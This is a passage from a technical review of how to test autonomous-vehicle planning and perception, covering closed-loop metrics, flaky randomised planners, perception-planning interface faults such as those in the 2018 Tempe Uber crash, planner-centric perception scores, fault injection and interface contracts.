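The warning about open-loop distance has held up better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for end-to-end models. Across seven models, the rank correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop score was −0.36. If distance predicted the ranking perfectly, the correlation would be −1, because a smaller distance would always mean a better score. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship,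 but the result gives a team little reason to rely on distance.

NAVSIM, another open-loop benchmark, matched closed-loop results much better. It scores a predicted path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort instead of its distance from a human's path. Across eight models, its correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. One cautious model, SafeDrive, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Open-loop tests that check rules can therefore be a useful first filter, but the planner still needs closed-loop tests.

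### Planners that use random numbers

Moll, Şucan and Kavraki (2014) concluded in *An Extensible Benchmarking Infrastructure for Motion Planning Algorithms* that a single run isn't enough to judge a sampling-based planner, and that testers need the distribution of results over many runs.

The variation can be large. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ST-pRRTC*, gave several planners the same 100 problems, in which a robot arm had to move among flying spheres. They repeated the test with three seeds, the numbers that start a random sequence. With half a second per problem, a planner called SI-RRT solved 41% of the problems with one seed and 93% with another. With three seconds, it solved all of them with every seed. A pass rate therefore means little without a time limit. *TCBiRRT* (2026), which tests a two-armed space robot, defines the rate accordingly:

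*p*(*t*) = *n*ₜ / *n*

where *n*ₜ is the number of runs, out of *n*, that find a path within time *t*.

Suppose a planner finds a path in time in 95% of runs, and a team tests it once in each of 50 scenes. The chance that all 50 tests pass is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the test suite will usually fail even if nobody has changed the code. If the team responds by allowing each test up to three attempts and accepting any success, a planner that fails half the time would still pass 87.5% of the tests.

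A better test sets a required rate and runs each scene many times with different seeds. Unlike successive video frames, these runs are independent, so the earlier formula applies. 100 runs without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3%, for that scene only. Fixing the seed helps reproduce a fault, but it tests only one of the planner's possible random sequences.

The required rate should cover only failures to find a path in time, because a vehicle can have a fallback for those, such as a controlled stop. If the planner returns even one path through an obstacle in its input, that is a fault. Testers also have to report failures alongside averages. Moll and colleagues warn that if a planner fails in 99 of 100 runs, its average path length comes from a single run.

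Some of the randomness may come from the simulator. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied a lift dispatcher that makes random choices in a predictable simulator, and a mobile robot whose results vary mainly because of timing and physics calculations in the simulation. A tester can separate the two causes by fixing the planner's seed and repeating the run, because any variation that remains has another source. Valle and colleagues also found that cutting a failing test down to the part that triggers the failure often made the failure easier to reproduce.

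Learned planners can be random in two ways. Many generate paths from random noise, and retraining them with another seed produces a different network. Pei and colleagues averaged their benchmark scores over five trained versions, which is a fair way to compare methods. A manufacturer installs only one version, so its unit tests have to measure the installed version.

### Planner faults and perfect input

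Tests at this level can expose wrong calculations, unsafe paths, late answers, poor choices among candidates and small errors that build up over time, but only if the oracle includes the relevant rule. Several of Look's planners cut corners through the oncoming lane, for which nuPlan deducts points. HUGSIM, another simulator that Look used, doesn't check the direction of traffic, so it deducts no points for the same fault. A fault can also stay hidden because the test scenes never require the manoeuvre that would reveal it. For example, PDM-Closed can't change lanes, yet it scores above 90 on nuPlan.

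All of these tests assume that the planner receives the exact position of every object. A real detector will miss some pedestrians, report objects that aren't there and get positions wrong. SMIRK's requirements, for instance, allow a position error of up to 50 cm. If the detector places a pedestrian 50 cm too far away, a planner that keeps exactly 2 metres from the reported position will leave a real gap of 1.5 metres, even though both modules have passed their unit tests.

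## Which faults appear only when perception and planning are joined?

Neither module has an error that explains the missing 50 cm in that example. The planner treats a reported position as exact, but nobody guaranteed that it was. Engineers can write an interface contract that states what one module guarantees about its output and what the next module assumes. Integration faults arise when the contract is missing or wrong, or when the code breaks it.

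Many failures of a complete stack have simpler causes than the faults in the table, which can survive good unit tests of both modules. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searched in simulation for scenarios that led to crashes and traffic violations, and found 30 new bugs in Autoware and in Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with the CARLA simulator. Most were ordinary logic errors. In one, Autoware's perception reported a vehicle cutting in, but the planner ignored it. A unit test of the planner could have found that bug, because the test needs only a correct object list.

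| Fault | Example with the shuttle bus | Lowest test level likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched units, coordinates or message fields | The prediction module reads relative speed as speed over the ground | Integration |
| Late or stale data | The planner uses an object list that is 0.3 seconds old | Integration, with realistic delays |
| Differing meanings of a class or confidence score | The planner ignores an object because its class is uncertain | Integration |
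| Lost object history | A pedestrian's class changes and the record of her movement disappears | Integration, with sequences of frames |
| Errors that persist across frames | The detector misses a wheelchair user in every frame | Unit, if testers score whole encounters with such people; otherwise integration or system |
| A planner trained on cleaner inputs than it receives | A pedestrian vanishes from the list for one frame and the shuttle speeds up | Integration, with real perception output |
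| Feedback | Braking tilts the camera and the detector loses the pedestrian | Closed-loop integration or system |

### Faults in the messages

Mismatched coordinates are easy to produce because each convention makes sense on its own. Suppose the shuttle's perception module reports speeds relative to the shuttle, and the prediction module reads them as speeds over the ground. When the shuttle travels at 8.3 m/s, the prediction module will treat a parked car ahead as approaching at 8.3 m/s, and a car moving ahead at the shuttle's own speed as parked. On a drone, a similar mismatch can arise between height above the ground and height above sea level.

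Kim, Liu and colleagues found a subtler case in Autoware. The perception layer measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the vehicle, which is safe only if the planner allows for the vehicle's size. The planner also treated the vehicle as a point, so in a turn the edge of the bumper hit the obstacle. The front corners of a vehicle 4 metres long and 2 metres wide are about 2.2 metres from its centre, so an obstacle reported at that distance may already be touching it. A unit test of perception would pass if the ground-truth distances were also measured from the centre.

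A message can also be correct when one module sends it and wrong by the time another uses it. If an object list is 0.3 seconds old, a shuttle at 8.3 m/s has moved 2.5 metres since the sensors recorded the scene. Modules therefore timestamp their messages and discard old ones, but the code that does this can be faulty too. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Autoware code that handled signals from both perception and an external source. When the perception message was too old, the code deleted the external signals and kept the outdated perception signals. A test in which every message arrives on time can't reveal this fault.

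Simulators can also hide lateness. DriveFuzz keeps the driving software on the simulator's clock, so the software waits whenever the simulation runs slowly. This prevents false failures, but it can give the software more computing time per simulated second than it would have per second on the road.

Modules can also use the same message format but interpret the message differently. Behavior Agent's planner treated stop signs as red lights, so the vehicle stopped at the sign and waited indefinitely for a green light.

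Confidence scores can lead to the same kind of mistake. Suppose a detector has clear evidence of an object in the road but can't classify it reliably. It gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.4, "cyclist" 0.35 and "post" 0.25, and reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.4. That score applies to the class, but a planner might treat it as the probability that the object exists. If the planner ignores everything below 0.5, the shuttle drives on towards the object.

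Without a contract, engineers can even disagree about which module is at fault. At the bottom of a steep descent, Autoware's lidar can register the flat road ahead as an obstacle, so the vehicle stops and stays there. Kim, Liu and colleagues attribute this to sensing and perception. Wang, Zhou and colleagues studied a similar failure on slopes in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025), ruled out the perception modules and attributed it to planning. Either view is defensible if nobody has specified which module must filter out the road surface.

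### Lost histories and the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was travelling at 71 km/h when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 107 metres away. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

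Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal based on its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to travel along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software assumed that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
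|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between staying still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
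| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 6 metres in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the start of the emergency. A continuous record of the pedestrian's positions would have shown her moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane. Instead, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still.

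The software also predicted the wrong path when it kept some of the history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the object's class had briefly stayed the same, so the software could use earlier positions, though only from the previous 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, respectively. It still predicted travel along the left lane, because that was the path it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

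The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when it began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

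The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. Maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design didn't allow hard braking only to reduce the impact. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If the brakes had reached full force immediately, braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later removed action suppression and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

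Tests at several levels could have exposed these faults:

- A unit test of perception could have exposed the classification failure, if it included recordings of people pushing bicycles across a road at night.
- An integration test could have exposed the discarded history by feeding real perception output into path prediction. A perfect object list would have labelled her a pedestrian in every frame, and the software could then have predicted a crossing from her movement.
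- A review of the requirements could have caught the missing goal for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber already trained its operators to expect them.
- A system test on a closed track, with no intervention by the operator, could have shown the effect of action suppression. A unit test would have passed, because the planner did what its design specified.

Thatcham Research, a British organisation, showed after the crash that the closed-track test was feasible by moving a dummy pushing a bicycle across the path of a standard Volvo of the same model. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed at impact. Uber had switched that braking system off during automated driving because of two other integration problems. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake module couldn't prioritise between commands from the two systems.

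Ordinary road testing had not led Uber to correct these faults, although its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally met people crossing away from junctions. Uber later replayed the crash in simulation with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed classification, path prediction and braking together, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the history alone would have helped.

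### Errors that persist across frames

Uber's software kept changing its classification. An error that stays the same can be equally dangerous.

Suppose a vehicle has 25 frames in which to recognise a pedestrian, as in the earlier stopping-distance example, and its tracker accepts an object only after three detections in a row. The detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, let *f*(*n*) be the chance that *n* frames contain no run of three detections. A sequence without such a run must begin with a miss, with one detection and a miss, or with two detections and a miss. The frames that follow must not contain a run of three either. This gives

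*f*(*n*) = 0.1 *f*(*n* − 1) + 0.09 *f*(*n* − 2) + 0.081 *f*(*n* − 3)

with *f*(0) = *f*(1) = *f*(2) = 1. The chance is 27% after three frames, 0.5% after ten, and about 5 in 10 million after 25. The result is very different if the detector always misses the same people:

| How the misses occur | Share of frames missed | Chance that the tracker never accepts the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, for every pedestrian | 10% | About 5 in 10 million |
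| In every frame for 1% of pedestrians, independently for the rest | 10% | About 1 in 100 |
| In every frame for 10% of pedestrians, never for the rest | 10% | 1 in 10 |

A unit test that only counts frames gives all three detectors the same score. In the middle row, the pedestrians that the detector misses in every frame account for only a tenth of the missed frames but nearly all the failures.

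A tracker that requires three detections in a row will never accept a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every third frame. If the detector instead missed a third of frames at random, the tracker would fail to accept the pedestrian in only about 1 encounter in 100. Accepting any three detections within five frames would fix the problem with regular misses, but no tracking rule can help if the detector never finds the pedestrian.

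Persistent misses occur in real software. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced faults that developers had reported in Autoware's perception. In seven groups of cases, the software failed to recognise objects such as large buses, traffic cones, or cyclists close to a car. A second detector may not help. In the cyclist case, one lidar detector missed the cyclist because the cyclist's points overlapped with the car's, and a separate clustering method merged the two into a single obstacle. In another case, the size limit for trucks was too low, an error in ordinary code that extra frames wouldn't correct.

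Testers can find such errors in a unit test if they score complete encounters and include the right objects. Integration tests add the tracker's rule and show whether the planner receives the object in time to brake.

### Clean training data and feedback

If the detector keeps missing an object, the object never reaches the planner's list. Brief gaps can also cause trouble if the planner learned from lists that had none. Suppose a team trains the shuttle's planner on labelled recordings that list every visible pedestrian in every frame, so a pedestrian disappears from the list only after leaving the scene. On the road, the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, or about once a second at ten frames a second. The planner may respond as it did in training and speed up because the road seems clear.

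A tracker can fill these gaps, but it creates another difference from the training data. If the tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, as in the lidar example from Salay and colleagues, a pedestrian who has left can stay on the tracker's list for almost a second. The planner may never have trained on such outdated entries.

Labels can also contain too much information. Annotators who can look ahead in a recording may mark a pedestrian behind a van before the vehicle's sensors could have detected anyone. A planner trained on those labels can learn to slow down at the right moment by relying on information it won't have on the road. High scores in nuPlan, where object positions are perfect, don't rule out any of these problems. Hand-written planners can depend on clean inputs too, but a developer can at least look for that assumption in the code.

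Feedback faults arise when the vehicle's own movement changes what its sensors can detect. Suppose a warehouse robot has a forward camera that covers 45 degrees on each side. It detects a person 31 degrees to its left and turns 20 degrees to the right to leave more room. The person is now 51 degrees to the left, outside the camera's view. If the planner forgets objects that the detector no longer reports, the robot may turn back towards the person, even though the detector and the planner have each handled their inputs correctly.

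Kim, Liu and colleagues found a feedback fault that began with a wrong setting in Autoware's controller, which steers towards a point some distance ahead on the planned path. The minimum distance to that point was too large, so the vehicle cut across the kerb when it entered a sharp right-hand bend at low speed. Perception then failed to identify the objects on this unexpected course, and the vehicle hit fences or street lights. A recording of a correctly driven bend wouldn't contain the view from this course, so finding the fault requires a closed-loop test.

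### How common are these faults?

Two studies of open-source driving software give a partial answer. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) classified 499 bugs in Autoware and Baidu's Apollo by cause. Chen and colleagues classified 1,331 bug fixes in the same two projects, up to November 2023, by type of repair. The second study's percentages are shares of all the repair patterns recorded, because one fix could involve several.

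| Subject | Garcia and colleagues: share of 499 bugs | Chen and colleagues: share of repair patterns in 1,331 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.0% (wrong data structures, pointers or type conversions) | 13.6% (data flow) |
| Configuration | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Interfaces | 1.0% internal, 1.2% external | 0.6% (consistency between interfaces) |
| Interaction between modules | No separate category | 6.5% |

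The two studies use different categories, so the columns don't show a trend. The later study's data flow category includes data passed between functions inside one module, so 13.6% isn't the share of faults between perception and planning. The earlier study's higher figure for configuration includes many faults that would never reach a road, because 79 of the 136 configuration bugs prevented the software from building or installing properly. Other configuration faults can be dangerous, such as the controller setting that sent Autoware over the kerb.

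The low figures for interfaces probably understate the problem, because Chen and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file, and repairing an interface often means changing both the sender and the receiver. The share for interaction between modules ranged from 4.6% in Autoware to 12.4% in Apollo. The researchers concluded that integration testing of driving software needs more attention.

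Both studies also depend on what developers recognised as bugs and repaired in the code. A team may correct a persistent miss by collecting images and retraining the detector, without changing the code. Uber's rule for discarding histories was part of the design, so a similar study of Uber's software before the crash might not have counted it as a bug.

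## How can the link between perception and planning be tested?

To find integration faults before they cause a crash, testers need to know how perception errors affect the planner. They can score each error by how much it changes the plan, feed the planner deliberately wrong inputs, check each module against an interface contract, or trace a crash back to a module.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

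Recall falls by the same amount whether a detector misses a pedestrian ahead of the shuttle or a car parked behind it. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score that distinguishes these two errors. They run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the ground-truth object list and once with the detector's, and measure how much the planner's outputs differ.

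Their planner is a neural network that imitates recorded driving. Instead of a single path, it gives a probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square around it, for every quarter of a second over about four seconds. Let *P*ₜ(*x*) be the probability of square *x* at time *t* with the true objects, and *Q*ₜ(*x*) the probability with the detected ones. The planner KL-divergence is then

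Σₜ Σₓ *P*ₜ(*x*) ln( *P*ₜ(*x*) / *Q*ₜ(*x*) )

A perfect object list scores 0, and a larger score means a bigger change in the plan. In a simplified example covering a single moment, the shuttle can be in only two places, short of a crossing or beyond it. With a pedestrian on the list, the planner gives the shuttle a 90% chance of being short of the crossing. If the detector misses the pedestrian and that chance falls to 20%, the score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the detector instead misses a car parked behind the shuttle and the chance falls from 90% to 88%, the score is only 0.002.

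Philion and colleagues tried the score on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, the score was worse if those vehicles were close or fast. The benchmark's own detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and other properties, hardly changed. In the scene where one leading detector scored worst, it reported a false object directly in front of the car. In the scene where it scored best, it reported several pedestrians who weren't there, but they made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues recommend using the score alongside ordinary ones, partly because a driverless taxi also has to find people on the pavement.

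Online workers then compared two versions of the same short scene, each with different artificial errors, and picked the more dangerous one. In all 75 scenes, the planner KL-divergence and the benchmark's score gave opposite answers. Of 730 responses, 79% matched the planner KL-divergence and 21% matched the benchmark, so the 79% applies only to cases where the two metrics differ. Some comments also suggest that workers misunderstood the task and thought they were watching a collision.

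A large change of plan isn't necessarily dangerous, though. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) describes a car that makes a long detour around a nonexistent traffic cone and hits nothing. In another example, an error shifts the path only slightly and the car hits a real cone.

Their alternative uses the penalties, or costs, that many planners assign to possible actions. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for hitting a cone and 5 for braking hard. If the cone is beside the car's path, driving on has no penalty, so it is 5 points better than braking. If perception wrongly places the cone in the path, driving on is 5 points worse than braking, so the error has shifted the comparison by 10 points. If perception instead reports a 40% chance that the cone is in the path, driving on has an expected penalty of 4. The car still drives on, so comparing only the chosen paths would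 show no change, even though the advantage over braking has shrunk from 5 points to 1.

The two scores also differ when perception misses a stationary vehicle ahead of a car that needs about 30 metres to stop. The planner KL-divergence gets worse the closer the missed vehicle is. Li and Yang's score is worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would hit the vehicle even if perception had detected it. Li and Yang's score therefore isolates the collisions that perception could have prevented, but it undervalues braking that would only have reduced the severity of the impact.

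Ten drivers compared pairs of scenes with real perception errors, and they agreed with Li and Yang's score over the planner KL-divergence by 61% to 39%. Over 15 rounds of training, a detector's benchmark score tended to keep rising, but both planner-based scores improved little after the seventh round, apparently because the later training improved detections that hardly affected driving.

A more basic weakness of planner-based scores is that they change whenever the planner changes. Hoss and colleagues point out that even a minor update would require a team to recompute its perception results, which they consider impractical when software updates are frequent. Li and Yang say that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that a team should verify the planner first. An unverified planner that ignores cyclists would give a missed cyclist a score of 0. Recomputing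 scores on recorded data may be feasible, but a pass mark chosen for the old planner may mean something different for the new one.

### Feeding the planner realistic errors

A planner-based score covers only the errors that a detector made on a particular set of recordings. Testers can test other errors by injecting them, for example with a perception error model, which statistically imitates a perception module's mistakes. They give the model the true objects in a scene, and it returns a list of objects that the detector might have produced. They can then run the planner on hundreds of versions of one scene without camera images.

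The simplest models of perception errors shift every object by a random amount and delete a fixed share of them. Real detectors make more complicated mistakes. A camera-based detector may report one car twice at different distances, or get the direction of a whole row of parked cars wrong. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to reproduce such patterns. They ran three camera-based detectors on nuScenes recordings and trained a version of the network for each, using the detector's output, the true objects and a map.

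A set of hidden numbers determines which mistakes EMPERROR produces. The researchers searched for dangerous mistakes by adjusting these numbers to bring the planned path as close as possible to another object. They kept each number within one, two or three standard deviations of its average for the scene, so the mistakes stayed plausible. The table gives the share of scenes in which a learned planner's path hit something within three seconds.

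| Detector | Its real output | Typical errors from EMPERROR | Worst errors found within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

For BEVFormer, the collision rate rose by 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20%. The errors that caused the increase were generally no larger than DETR3D's errors on the same recordings. Many of the failures involved sudden braking, or acceleration in stationary traffic.

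These rates don't predict crashes on the road. The search picks the worst errors it can find, so it doesn't show how often they would occur. The planner was a simple prototype that hit something in about 3% of scenes even with typical errors. The test was also open-loop, so the planner couldn't correct its path. An error model can imitate only the kinds of mistakes in its training data, so if the recordings contain no wheelchair users, it has no examples of how the detector fails on them.

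In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) let the simulated car drive, but the other vehicles followed fixed paths. They first tuned the system until 100 random samples from an error model caused no collision in any of five scenarios. Then they searched for errors that would cause one, starting by hiding another vehicle from the planner. If this led to a crash, they shortened the time the vehicle stayed hidden. Next they replaced missed detections with small errors in position and direction, as long as the crash still happened.

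In a left turn across traffic, the car crashed after a single missed detection out of 390, with an average position error of 6 cm. The perception output in that run had a nuScenes detection score of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the harmful sequences scored better than 99% of the detector's real results on a set of recordings. A high perception score therefore does not guarantee that the planner can cope with the remaining errors.

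Such sequences may be rare. When the researchers made random changes to them, the crashes soon disappeared, even while the perception scores stayed high. Nobody knows their total probability. The earlier random test produced no collisions in 100 samples, but by the formula for clean trials, the failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as about 3%. The search is more useful for debugging. Some of the sequences misled the tracker by moving an object's reported position a little at a time, which gives developers something specific to repair.

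### Injecting faults into the sensors

Testers can also corrupt the sensor data and let the real perception software produce the errors. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) modelled 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults, from raindrops on the lens to a lidar knocked out of position. Their tool, FADE, runs Baidu's Apollo through the same simulated scenario with and without a fault. It records a violation only if the vehicle drove safely without the fault, which excludes failures that would have happened anyway. Violations include collisions, obstructing other road users, running red lights and failing to reach the destination.

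For each fault, FADE varies details such as the angle of the lidar and keeps the versions that increase the risk or change the vehicle's path most. The table shows some of the results.

| Sensor fault | Average number of violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera turned out of alignment | 0.6 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
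| Lidar beams lost through wear | 60.8 |
| Lidar turned out of alignment | 95.0 |

Apollo combines camera and lidar data. The lidar can often compensate for a misaligned camera, but the camera can't compensate for a misaligned lidar because Apollo relies on lidar for distances. When a camera fault tinted the image red, the software classified a green light as red and stopped the vehicle at the junction.

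FADE searches for harmful versions of each fault, so its results show that a fault can cause violations but not how often it will. Tian and colleagues also didn't measure how severe the violations were. They tried to reproduce selected failures on a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. The average share that recurred ranged from 60% for a covered lens to 92% for strong light shining on both sensors. The simulation was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to failures on the real vehicle.

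Injecting faults at the sensor needs no error model, so it is better suited to faults that are missing from a team's recordings. However, violations are harder to interpret. If rain makes the detector misplace a car and the autonomous vehicle then hits it, Tian and colleagues' comparison shows that the rain caused the collision, but not whether developers should improve the detector or make the planner more cautious.

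### Interface contracts

A contract between perception and planning defines in advance which module is at fault when a test fails. Suppose the shuttle's perception module guarantees that any reported pedestrian within 20 metres is at most 50 cm from the reported position. The planner assumes the same limit and stays at least 2.5 metres from that position, so the real gap is at least 2 metres. Testers can check the detector against the guarantee without running the planner. They can then give the planner the true scene with each pedestrian moved by up to 50 cm in any direction, and check that the real gap is still at least 2 metres. A detector error of 70 cm is a perception fault, while too small a gap after an error of 40 cm is a planning fault.

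Hoss and colleagues suggest contracts as a way to reuse perception test results when the planner changes. Perception needs new tests only if the new planner makes different assumptions, which the contract would show. For example, new tests would be needed if the old planner worked with less accurate positions and the new one needs them accurate to 20 cm.

Testers can also check perception against formal rules for safe driving instead of a particular planner. In a test that Hoss and colleagues describe, perception fails if the rules would allow an action in the perceived scene that is unsafe in the true one. Suppose the shuttle needs 16 metres to stop, and a pedestrian 17 metres ahead appears to be 21 metres ahead. Driving on for another half-second, or about 4 metres, seems safe but would leave only about 13 metres to stop, so the error counts as dangerous. If the shuttle reports 17 metres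 when the true distance is 21, it passes the test, although it may brake unnecessarily. The method assumes that the real planner obeys the rules, which testers have to check separately.

Learned perception makes any absolute guarantee difficult. A detector may only be able to place a pedestrian between 29 and 31 metres away with 95% confidence. If the planner then chooses an action that is safe at every distance in that range, the action has at least a 95% probability of being safe, which is far too low for a vehicle that meets thousands of pedestrians. Even that figure holds only if the detector's confidence is accurate, and a contract about the positions of reported objects doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector misses.

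### From module errors to the risk of leaving a taxiway

Contracts with probabilities are easier to use on a machine with a simple task. Several research groups have studied an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a neural network, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A controller uses the estimates to turn left, turn right or go straight.

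In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the TaxiNet network with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on a representative set of images and built confusion matrices, which record how often each true state leads to each estimate. Together with the controller and the aircraft's movement, these matrices form a model small enough to analyze the risk exactly.

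In a simplified version with invented figures, the aircraft can be in the centre of the taxiway, to one side, or off it. It starts in the centre.

| True position | What the network reports | Probability | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 98% | Centre |
| Centre | One side | 2% | Side |
| Side | The correct side | 95% | Centre |
| Side | Centre | 4% | Side |
| Side | The opposite side | 1% | Off the taxiway |

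The aircraft spends about 2% of its time to one side, and from there it has a 1% chance of leaving the taxiway at each step. The risk is about 0.0002 per step, or roughly 2% over 100 steps. An engineer can use this to work out how much better the network has to be. To cut the risk to 0.2%, for example, reports of the opposite side would have to fall from 1% to 0.1%.

This turns a unit-test result into a statement about the whole aircraft, and the size of the network doesn't matter because the model contains only the network's error rates. To make the aircraft safer, Păsăreanu and colleagues also added run-time guards, which analyse the network's behaviour on individual inputs during operation.

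The result depends on the images used to build the table. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a table that pools images from both can give an imprecise answer. In the invented example, suppose the network reports the opposite side 0.1% of the time in bright light and 1.9% in the dark. With equal numbers of bright and dark images, the pooled rate is still 1% and the calculated risk is still about 2%, but the real risk is about 0.2% on a bright day and almost 4% in the dark.

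The table also gives the same error probabilities for a given position at every step, regardless of how the network performed a moment earlier. The calculation therefore doesn't account for how errors would persist if a worn patch of paint misled TaxiNet in frame after frame.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives assumptions about the network that would keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centre line and 35 degrees of the correct heading, as safety requires. The method starts from the worst case, in which the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, instead of relying on measured error rates. The resulting assumptions are much like one side of an interface contract, and a team still has to find out whether the network satisfies them.

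Engineers can also calculate where the system is vulnerable. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) divides an aircraft's possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million points and calculates which ones lead to a violation. It repeats the calculation for an ideal system and attributes the difference to vision. Vision caused especially many violations near the edges of the runway, where there is least room to recover, so additional test images from there would be valuable. This kind of grid suits an aircraft described by three numbers, but a street with ten pedestrians would take far more numbers to describe.

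### Tracing failures to a module

For a complete driving stack, developers usually have to work backwards from failures. The MoDitector study by Wang and colleagues first measured how often a module's errors cause a run to fail. The researchers took 100 simulated scenarios that the Pylot stack had completed normally, then randomly shifted or resized the bounding boxes from its perception module. On average, 3% of runs failed with changes of up to 10%, 6% with changes of up to 20%, and 19% with changes of up to 50%. Results for the largest changes varied widely, with failure rates of 29%, 9% and 18% in three repetitions.

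However, these figures provide little information about the most dangerous perception errors. The researchers moved and resized boxes but never deleted one or added a false one, so the experiment didn't include a missed pedestrian.

MoDitector attributes a failure to one module only if every other module is free of error, so it has to separate a module's own errors from those caused by wrong inputs. If perception places a car one metre too far to the left, MoDitector shifts the car's true future path one metre to the left before comparing it with the prediction. It evaluates the planner by checking whether the planned path hits any object at the position that the earlier modules predicted.

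This is the definition that 47 of the 98 failures from AVFuzzer and 190 of the 265 from BehAVExplor, the two earlier search tools, did not meet. That doesn't mean that all of these were integration faults, because the definition depends on several assumptions:

- **The thresholds separate harmful errors from harmless ones.** A prediction error of more than 0.1 metres counts, after a reduction for distant objects, although few errors of that size caused failures in the researchers' own experiment. A low threshold makes it more likely that two modules will appear faulty at once.
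- **The cause lies in the last half-second before the collision.** MoDitector ignores earlier errors. In the Tempe crash, a half-second window would have left out every change of class.
- **The perception score reflects what matters.** The published formula averages over detected objects, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses completely doesn't enter the average. It also gives distant objects less weight in a way that raises the error. If the only object is more than half the sensor range away, even a perfect box exceeds the threshold.

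MoDitector uses the definition to guide its search. It varies the weather and the movement of other vehicles, and favours scenarios in which the chosen module makes large errors while the other modules make small ones. It found about 217 failures attributable to one module, while the best other method found 79 in the same time.

To check the attributions, the researchers reran each failure with the blamed module's output replaced. Perfect perception prevented 89% of the collisions blamed on perception, and replacing the prediction output prevented 89% of those blamed on prediction. Replacing the planning and control output with immediate braking prevented all the collisions blamed on planning and control, but this is weaker evidence because braking can prevent a collision whichever module caused it.

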